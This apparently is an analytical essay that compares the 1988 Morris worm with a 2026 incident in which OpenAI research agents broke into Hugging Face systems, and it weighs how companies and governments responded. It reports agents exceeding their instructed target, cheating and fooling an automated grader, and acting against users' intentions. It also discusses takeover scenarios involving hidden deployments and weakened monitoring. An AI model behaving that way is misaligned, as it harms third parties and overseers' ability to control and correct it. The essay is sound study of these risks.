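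Administrators had some reason to wait. The first update introduced a new fault that let attackers crash the server. The developers replaced it on 8 August, but the replacement didn't build properly for everyone, so they issued another the next day. Administrators were also confused about which programs needed replacing, and some suppliers recommended far more work than necessary. But an administrator could have avoided the main danger by changing one line in a settings file and restarting the server, which would have inconvenienced hardly any visitors. Caution therefore explains a delay of ten days much better than one of six weeks.

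The worm seems to have prompted some people to act when the announcement had not. In the month before it appeared, the vulnerable share fell only from just over two-thirds to just under 60%. By mid-November it had halved to about three in ten, according to *Security holes aren't being filled* (Lemos, 2002). Many people therefore acted only after the attack had begun, and a large minority still hadn't acted two months later.

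In a 2004 mailing-list message, the network engineer Sean Donelan wrote that, as a rule of thumb, about 40% of vulnerable machines get patched before an attack, regardless of the flaw or its publicity. That agrees with Rescorla's figure, though Donelan was replying to a message about Rescorla's study.

Patching 40% of vulnerable machines protects those machines but only slows a worm's spread among the rest. A worm that picks addresses at random grows at a rate proportional to the number of machines it can infect, so removing 40% of them cuts the early rate to 60% and makes each doubling take 1.67 times as long (1 ÷ 0.6). A worm that doubled every 26 minutes, as Code Red did, would then double every 43. Growing from one machine to about 130,000 takes 17 doublings, or about 12 hours instead of 7, which gives the owners of unpatched machines about five more hours.

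### Learning to respond and learning to prevent

Spafford's verdict of failure is too harsh in some respects. Defenders in 1988 wrote their patches while the worm was spreading. By 2002, researchers were finding serious flaws first, and suppliers were distributing patches weeks or months before worms exploited those flaws. An antivirus industry that had barely existed in 1988 was analysing new malware every day. Spafford considered CERT's impact questionable by 2003, because its announcements came out weeks or months after those on public mailing lists, if at all. But this also means that faster channels existed by then, and he thought that many people working together did better than a single centre.

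Some prevention worked too. The Morris worm could guess passwords quickly because every user could read the file that held them in encrypted form. A few versions of Unix had already moved them to a protected file, and by 2003 every modern version had. Programmers who searched their own code after the worm also found and fixed other overflows, including at least two that had been there for years.

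| Lesson | Known by | How far defenders had applied it |
|---|---|---|
| Response: give victims one place to call | November 1988 | CERT opened in December 1988, for two networks |
| Response: connect teams in different countries | October 1989 | Regional systems in Europe from 2000 and Asia from 2003 |
| Prevention: hide the encrypted passwords | 1989 at the latest | Every modern version of Unix by 2003 |
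| Prevention: switch off services people don't need | Before the worm | Mac OS X by 2003, but not Windows |
| Prevention: stop input from overrunning memory | Before the worm | Still incomplete in 2024 |

The password fix succeeded because a handful of suppliers made one change, and every new machine then had the protection without its owner doing anything. Preventing overflows required thousands of programmers to avoid an easy mistake every time they wrote code, in a language whose standard library still included the unsafe routines. Patching required millions of owners to act. Response was easier to organise because the people who did the work wanted the result and could begin with a few colleagues.

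There were also financial reasons to respond to attacks rather than prevent them. Slayton and Clarke point out that buyers cannot easily judge how secure a system is, so a supplier that spends heavily on security gets little credit for it. At the review in 1988, some participants argued that preventing such attacks might cost more than cleaning up after them, since an administrator can restore lost files from a backup. That argument was reasonable for a worm that destroyed nothing, but it is a poor one when the attacker steals secrets or breaks centrifuges, because a backup cannot undo that damage.

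Microsoft changed course in January 2002, half a year after Code Red. Bill Gates sent employees a memo on what he called Trustworthy Computing, telling them to choose security over new features whenever the two conflicted. The results took time to reach customers. Slammer struck a year later through software that Microsoft had sold before the memo, and Spafford was still criticising the default settings of Windows at the end of 2003. In August 2004, almost 16 years after the Morris worm, an update to Windows XP switched on a firewall, which blocks unwanted connections, for everyone who installed it.

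In February 2024, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director urged software makers to adopt memory-safe languages, which automatically prevent a program from writing outside the memory set aside for its data. Its report listed the Morris worm among the attacks that such languages could have prevented. Such languages had existed for decades. Spafford said in 2003 that the internet might be safer if Unix's creators had written it in Cobol, a business language that dates from 1959.

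## Whether visible AI failures change what people do

Defenders understood the Morris worm within days, yet programmers were still making the mistake behind its finger attack decades later. An AI failure could likewise alarm people without changing much of what they do. The break-in at Hugging Face is the best test so far of the third premise, that observers recognise a threat class, and the fourth, that defenders apply the lessons in time. OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in on 21 July 2026, so by early December people had had about nineteen weeks to react.

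### What an effective warning needs

Researchers who want governments to halt the development of more capable AI have proposed eight criteria for a warning shot that leads to an adequate response. The table applies them to the break-in.

| Criterion | What it requires | The July 2026 break-in |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | The event happens at all | Met |
| Timely | It comes while people can still prevent worse | Unknown |
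| Visceral | It makes a strong impression | Met inside AI companies, barely outside |
| Sudden | People experience it as a single moment | Mostly met |
| Unexpected | It surprises people who doubted the danger | Partly met |
| Attribution | People believe that AI caused it | Met |
| Backlash | It turns people against further AI development | Mixed |
| Available response | A worked-out policy is ready and has advocates | Met for outside inspection, not for slowing down |

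The Hugging Face breach was easy to attribute because OpenAI named its own models (The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). The announcement also gave people a single event to react to, although the agents' activity had built up since the spring.

The incident made a stronger impression on some people than on others. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). But hardly anyone outside the industry lost anything. By contrast, when criminals held the billing systems of the US fuel company Colonial Pipeline to ransom in 2021, the company shut its pipeline and drivers queued for petrol. That attack did not reach the pipeline's controls, but it made more of an impression than the technically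 harder attack that cut off power to about 230,000 Ukrainians in 2015.

Specialists had some reason to expect the break-in. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* notes that METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. The scale of the break-in still surprised Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, who had imagined a few agents breaking out separately.

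Whether the warning came early enough depends on how fast agents improve. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, worried in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that within 6 to 12 months, or by some point between March and September 2027, a similar group of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Cotra thought in late August that in about six months agents would probably be able to keep a hidden rogue deployment running inside an AI company. Both are guesses, but they suggest that a response that takes years would come too late.

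The break-in produced less hostility to AI than one might expect, and some of the people closest to it wanted more AI, used for defence. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) lists the open letters and essays that followed. Three days after OpenAI's disclosure, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia argued that freely downloadable models give defenders more tools, and got Meta, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI to sign a letter supporting such models. On 27 July, Amodei called for mandatory safety testing. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, asked OpenAI for $100 million of computing power to help build cyber defences.

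The backlash criterion is the most debatable of the eight because it assumes the policy its proposers favour is right. Someone who thinks strong containment and monitoring would be enough would count a large investment in them as a success. The fourth premise requires only that defenders apply the lessons in time, whether or not they dislike AI.

The last criterion explains much of what happened next. There was already a working example of outside inspection, because METR had assessed agents inside four companies in the spring. Anthropic and OpenAI both extended the practice in the autumn, but nobody had a comparable method for slowing the whole industry down.

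### How alarm wears off

The sociologist Diane Vaughan described how organisations can get used to danger in her 1996 study of the *Challenger* space shuttle. On several early shuttle flights, hot gas damaged the rubber rings that sealed the joints of the booster rockets. Each shuttle came back safely, so engineers and managers gradually began to treat the damage as an acceptable risk. Vaughan called this process the normalization of deviance. In January 1986, the seals failed on *Challenger* after an unusually cold night, and seven people died.

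The people involved may be reasoning sensibly from the evidence they have. If none of METR's 44 incidents did serious harm, Laplace's rule gives a 1/46 chance, or about 2%, that the next one will, and every further harmless incident lowers that estimate. But the calculation is sound only if the next incident resembles the earlier ones. Incidents with weaker agents are poor evidence about stronger ones, just as flights in mild weather were poor evidence of how the seals would behave in the cold.

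Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect the same thing to happen with AI. They call it the "Lemoine effect", after a Google engineer who claimed in 2022 that a chatbot was sentient. On their website, If Anyone Builds It, they predict that each slightly more competent escape attempt will seem like old news until one succeeds. They point out that people in 2010 expected the world to take notice if an AI lied to its creators or tried to escape. When models did both in tests, they say, there was little reaction.

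OpenAI's failure to act on the early signs in May and June seems to fit this pattern. The company had already corrected most of the cheating it had found in training, so another odd case may have seemed routine. This is an inference, because OpenAI hasn't explained its staff's reasoning in detail.

titotal's reply to the worry about complacency is that failures would get worse as AI systems became more capable, and a series of worsening failures would be hard to ignore. This is plausible for failures that hurt people or cost a lot of money. It is less plausible for failures like the one in July, where the danger lay in what the agents could have done. Agents could become much more capable from one incident to the next while the visible damage stayed close to zero.

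People also have to learn of the failures in roughly the order they happened, and in 2026 they didn't. The public heard about the Hugging Face attack in July but didn't hear about the German wiki and the Medicare portal until September, although agents had begun using both before the attack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* describes Hugging Face as the most severe case the company has found so far. Someone following the news would have seen the worst case first and milder ones afterwards, and might reasonably have concluded that the problem was shrinking.

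### Explanations that are true but too narrow

People can also stay alarmed by each incident but learn nothing general from it if every incident has its own explanation. OpenAI's claim that the break-in was an outlier is the most serious example because the claim is partly right.

An incident with a rare combination of causes can still belong to a common kind of accident. Suppose twenty combinations of circumstances could each lead agents to break out, and each independently has a 5% chance of occurring in a given year. The chance that at least one occurs is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. Investigators could truthfully call each incident an outlier, even though at least one would happen in most years.

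Other explanations avoided the subject of misalignment. Marcus Hutchins, who stopped WannaCry in 2017, said OpenAI's announcement was "very obviously a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second" (Straight Arrow News' *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*). He may be right about OpenAI's motives, but a company can seek publicity for something that really happened. In Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, a social media user argues that the only intent in such a system comes from the prompt that starts it. The article replies that a company can be responsible for its models without fully controlling them. The user's argument also fits the evidence poorly, because the agents' instructions limited them to a different target.

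Amodei responded to two further ways of dismissing the incident. To the point that nobody was hurt, he replied that more capable agents with the same tendencies could have done catastrophic damage. To the suggestion that it was one company's failure, he replied that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic, and that every leading company should act as if the break-in had happened to it. Anthropic competes with OpenAI and might be expected to blame its rival's carelessness, so his refusal to do so makes his claim of an industry-wide problem somewhat more credible.

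OpenAI at first understood the incident primarily as a security issue, and only later as misaligned models using forbidden strategies on hard tasks. A security problem requires repairing servers, which OpenAI did on 5 and 6 July, but misaligned models also require changes to training. By late August, OpenAI was calling the incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world. The third premise therefore held inside the leading companies within about five weeks of the disclosure, though it held less well among outsiders who blamed the prompt or the publicity department.

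### What the incident means for the next one

Cotra considered the break-in a major warning shot and thought it might be the last clear one. She felt it was more than halfway from the cheating known six months earlier to a full AI takeover, in terms of the number of agents, how well they cooperated and how ambitious their plans were. Her scenario starts inside an AI company, where agents set up a hidden deployment, weaken monitoring, and recruit later and more capable models. She thought the July agents could easily have hidden better if they had been trying to fool human investigators instead of an automated grader, and that companies might also cover up later incidents.

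The Foundation for American Innovation is more hopeful about learning from accidents. Its essay borrows the term "normal accident" from Charles Perrow, a sociologist who argued in 1984, after the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, that even flawless management can't prevent every failure in a complex system. Perrow concluded that society might have to redesign or abandon some technologies. The foundation concludes nearly the opposite, that a society may accept occasional accidents because they are cheaper than rebuilding everything, and can learn from them how to prevent worse ones.

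This argument works when accidents do little damage compared with what people learn from them, as with the Morris worm and the July break-in. Accepting accidents becomes much more dangerous if the damage from a single one can grow from almost nothing to hundreds of billions of dollars within a year, as Amodei fears. The essay also assumes that investigators can work out what happened, though it admits that malicious groups won't disclose their methods.

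Yudkowsky and Soares think waiting for a decisive warning is a mistake, and they doubt that people would use one well. Their main example is COVID. Experts still dispute whether a laboratory leak started the pandemic, but If Anyone Builds It argues that even a small chance of a leak should have been enough to stop the riskiest research on making viruses more dangerous. That research largely continued as of August 2025. They also note that the United States responded to the attacks of 11 September 2001 by overthrowing the largely unrelated government of Iraq, because some officials already wanted to. They advise having a good plan ready, since people tend to adopt whatever plan is available after a shock.

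They also compare AI developers unfavourably with NASA. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, engineers traced the probable cause to damaged wiring near a leaking coolant line, in a cabin full of pure oxygen. They argue that AI developers just retrain a model until its bad behaviour becomes rare. OpenAI did better in 2026 by finding particular training tasks that had rewarded agents for breaking out. But unlike NASA, which could point to the wiring, OpenAI couldn't point to the part of the model that produced the behaviour, so it has no direct way to check that retraining has removed it.

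All of these writers want people to prepare now, and they differ mainly on whether later failures will be as easy to see and understand. The Medicare intrusion supports Cotra, since nobody reacted to it until OpenAI searched its old records. But OpenAI now monitors far more of its agents' activity, so it should catch agents as careless as those of July much sooner. The evidence from 2026 doesn't settle whether it would catch more careful agents.

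### What companies did

Many of the things people did after the break-in might have happened anyway. In the *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) statement of 28 July, for example, employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing down automated AI development. More than 1,200 people had signed by the next day (Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The statement appeared one week after OpenAI's disclosure but doesn't mention it. Its stated concern is that AI may soon automate AI research. The disclosure probably brought in some signatures, but we can't tell how many.

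The link between the incident and OpenAI's own changes is clearer. Altman said the incident forced the company to pause model training. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published on 26 August, sets out a plan for stronger security for research systems, more monitoring of models' written reasoning, more alignment work, and a central process for handling incidents. The company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold at that time.

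Under a new OpenAI rule, staff who receive the most severe kind of alert should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI also aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor finding something, so a pause should follow within about an hour of the finding. After the alert of 27 June, the tests continued for 22 days. The new rule would have called for a pause much sooner if that alert had counted as one of the most severe, but it might not have.

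Some of OpenAI's changes had more than one cause. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company began rewriting its main safety policy after its next model, Astra, came close to a critical level of hacking ability. According to the same article, the new monitoring requires about 20% extra computing power. That is a lot for a company short of computing power, and OpenAI may be tempted to cut it if several months pass without an incident. On 18 November, the company said it was monitoring all internal uses of its models that involved tools (EconoTimes, *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, 2026).

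Outside assessors also gained access. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR staff would work there with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research and two other groups. These groups publish independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Amodei had committed Anthropic to admitting outside assessors in the September essay that gave the break-in as one of two reasons for slowing down, so in this case a decision-maker has said the incident influenced him.

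Anthropic then delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that no security incident prompted the delay. The company will also try waiting 14 days before using a new, more capable model for research on improving later ones.

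Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated that the six weeks would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, or about 6% of that time, because the company's other research would continue. He estimated that the 14-day wait would do more if Anthropic kept it up, delaying the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. His figures come from an uncertain model, and he and Amodei are measuring different things. A delay can set a company back a lot in the race without giving everyone else much more time.

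### What governments did

The US government's response was mostly voluntary. On 4 August the government met the leading companies to clear up confusion about how it would regulate their most powerful models, but it kept the resulting framework private (*Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, Nolan 2026). Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in September that the framework had no process for companies to publicly report incidents caused by models they hadn't yet released. The July break-in was this kind of incident, because an unreleased research model did most of it.

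On 29 September, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It created no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarised its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The White House also took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, a move welcomed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026).

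Australia reacted more sharply to a smaller incident, the intrusion into its Medicare health system, which was disclosed three months late. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the intrusion "completely unacceptable", and *Information Age* reported in November that the government was planning a crackdown on AI.

Members of the US Congress had put forward three major AI bills by 4 December, according to the publication *Transformer*, but none had become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. One, the SAFE AI Act, would also place government evaluators inside AI companies, but most of its measures would start 18 months after it passed. If Congress passed it on 1 January 2027, those measures would start in July 2028, ten months after the end of the period Amodei was worried about.

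### The same imbalance as after 1988

The response in 2026 was about as fast as the one in 1988. The US Defense Department announced CERT 34 days after the Morris worm's release, and OpenAI published its plan 36 days after admitting its part in the break-in. In both cases, people found it easier to prepare for the next incident than to remove its causes. Three of the four parts of OpenAI's plan would contain or catch agents that are already trying to break out, and only the fourth, the work on alignment, deals with why they try.

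Impossible tasks illustrate the difference. OpenAI could repair or remove the unsolved tasks in its hacking test, much as suppliers patched finger in 1988. But according to the technical report, faults in the company's systems and the scale of training make it hard to ensure that every task can be solved as intended. New broken tasks will therefore keep appearing, as new buffer overflows did.

A more general remedy would be to stop rewarding agents for breaking out when a task is broken. This would be like switching to memory-safe languages. OpenAI says it is expanding the graders that check how an agent completed a task and reward it for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. It is also training agents to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents. If these measures work, they would remove the causes of failures far sooner than software makers did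 after 1988. But Google's accidental experiment shows that a penalty can teach a model to hide its cheating, so a fall in detected break-outs wouldn't be enough to show that the measures had worked.

OpenAI can make these changes for its own models without persuading thousands of programmers, but other companies have to make them separately. CERT's reach was similarly limited at first. It served only two networks, and the next large worm struck a third. Following Amodei's advice to act as if the break-in had happened to everyone would help, but in early December no law required companies to do so.

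### What only an investigation can teach

Outsiders could learn from the worm in 1988 because every infected machine held a copy. An AI agent leaves its victim much less to study. Hugging Face could reconstruct what the agents had done on its systems, but only OpenAI could see their instructions, reasoning and training. OpenAI released information gradually. On 23 July its president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions because the company was still investigating, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). The technical report came out more than a month later.

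Before the investigation, Cotra believed that the agents had wanted the answers to their tasks, that they had at most left occasional notes for one another, and that each was working for itself. She studies such systems for a living, but all three beliefs were wrong. Anyone drawing a lesson in July would have concluded that developers should hide their answer keys better. The agents were actually interested in fooling the grader, which is much more worrying in a model that may later help to test its successors.

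METR argues that independent researchers should lead such investigations or at least review them in depth. It wants them to establish whether agents tried to deceive people, whether they would have behaved worse in other circumstances, which training runs encouraged the behaviour, and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause. According to The Decoder, investigators would need to be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar cases. Ideally they could also remove parts of the training data and see whether the behaviour changed. METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months.

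The August inquiry fell well short of that, partly because the investigators couldn't run the research model. They could describe what the agents did and what the agents wrote about their reasons, but they couldn't test what the agents would have done with a different target or a stronger temptation. They also couldn't check independently whether OpenAI's new training would stop the agents. The assessors who arrived in the autumn may be able to answer such questions about newer models, if their agreements cover them.

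A developer could still decide not to disclose an incident that no outsider has noticed. Amodei has proposed a law that would require companies to disclose serious incidents publicly, and Lifland, who disagrees with him about much else, supports it. Such a law would help most with cases like the Medicare intrusion, where the victim didn't know anything had happened.
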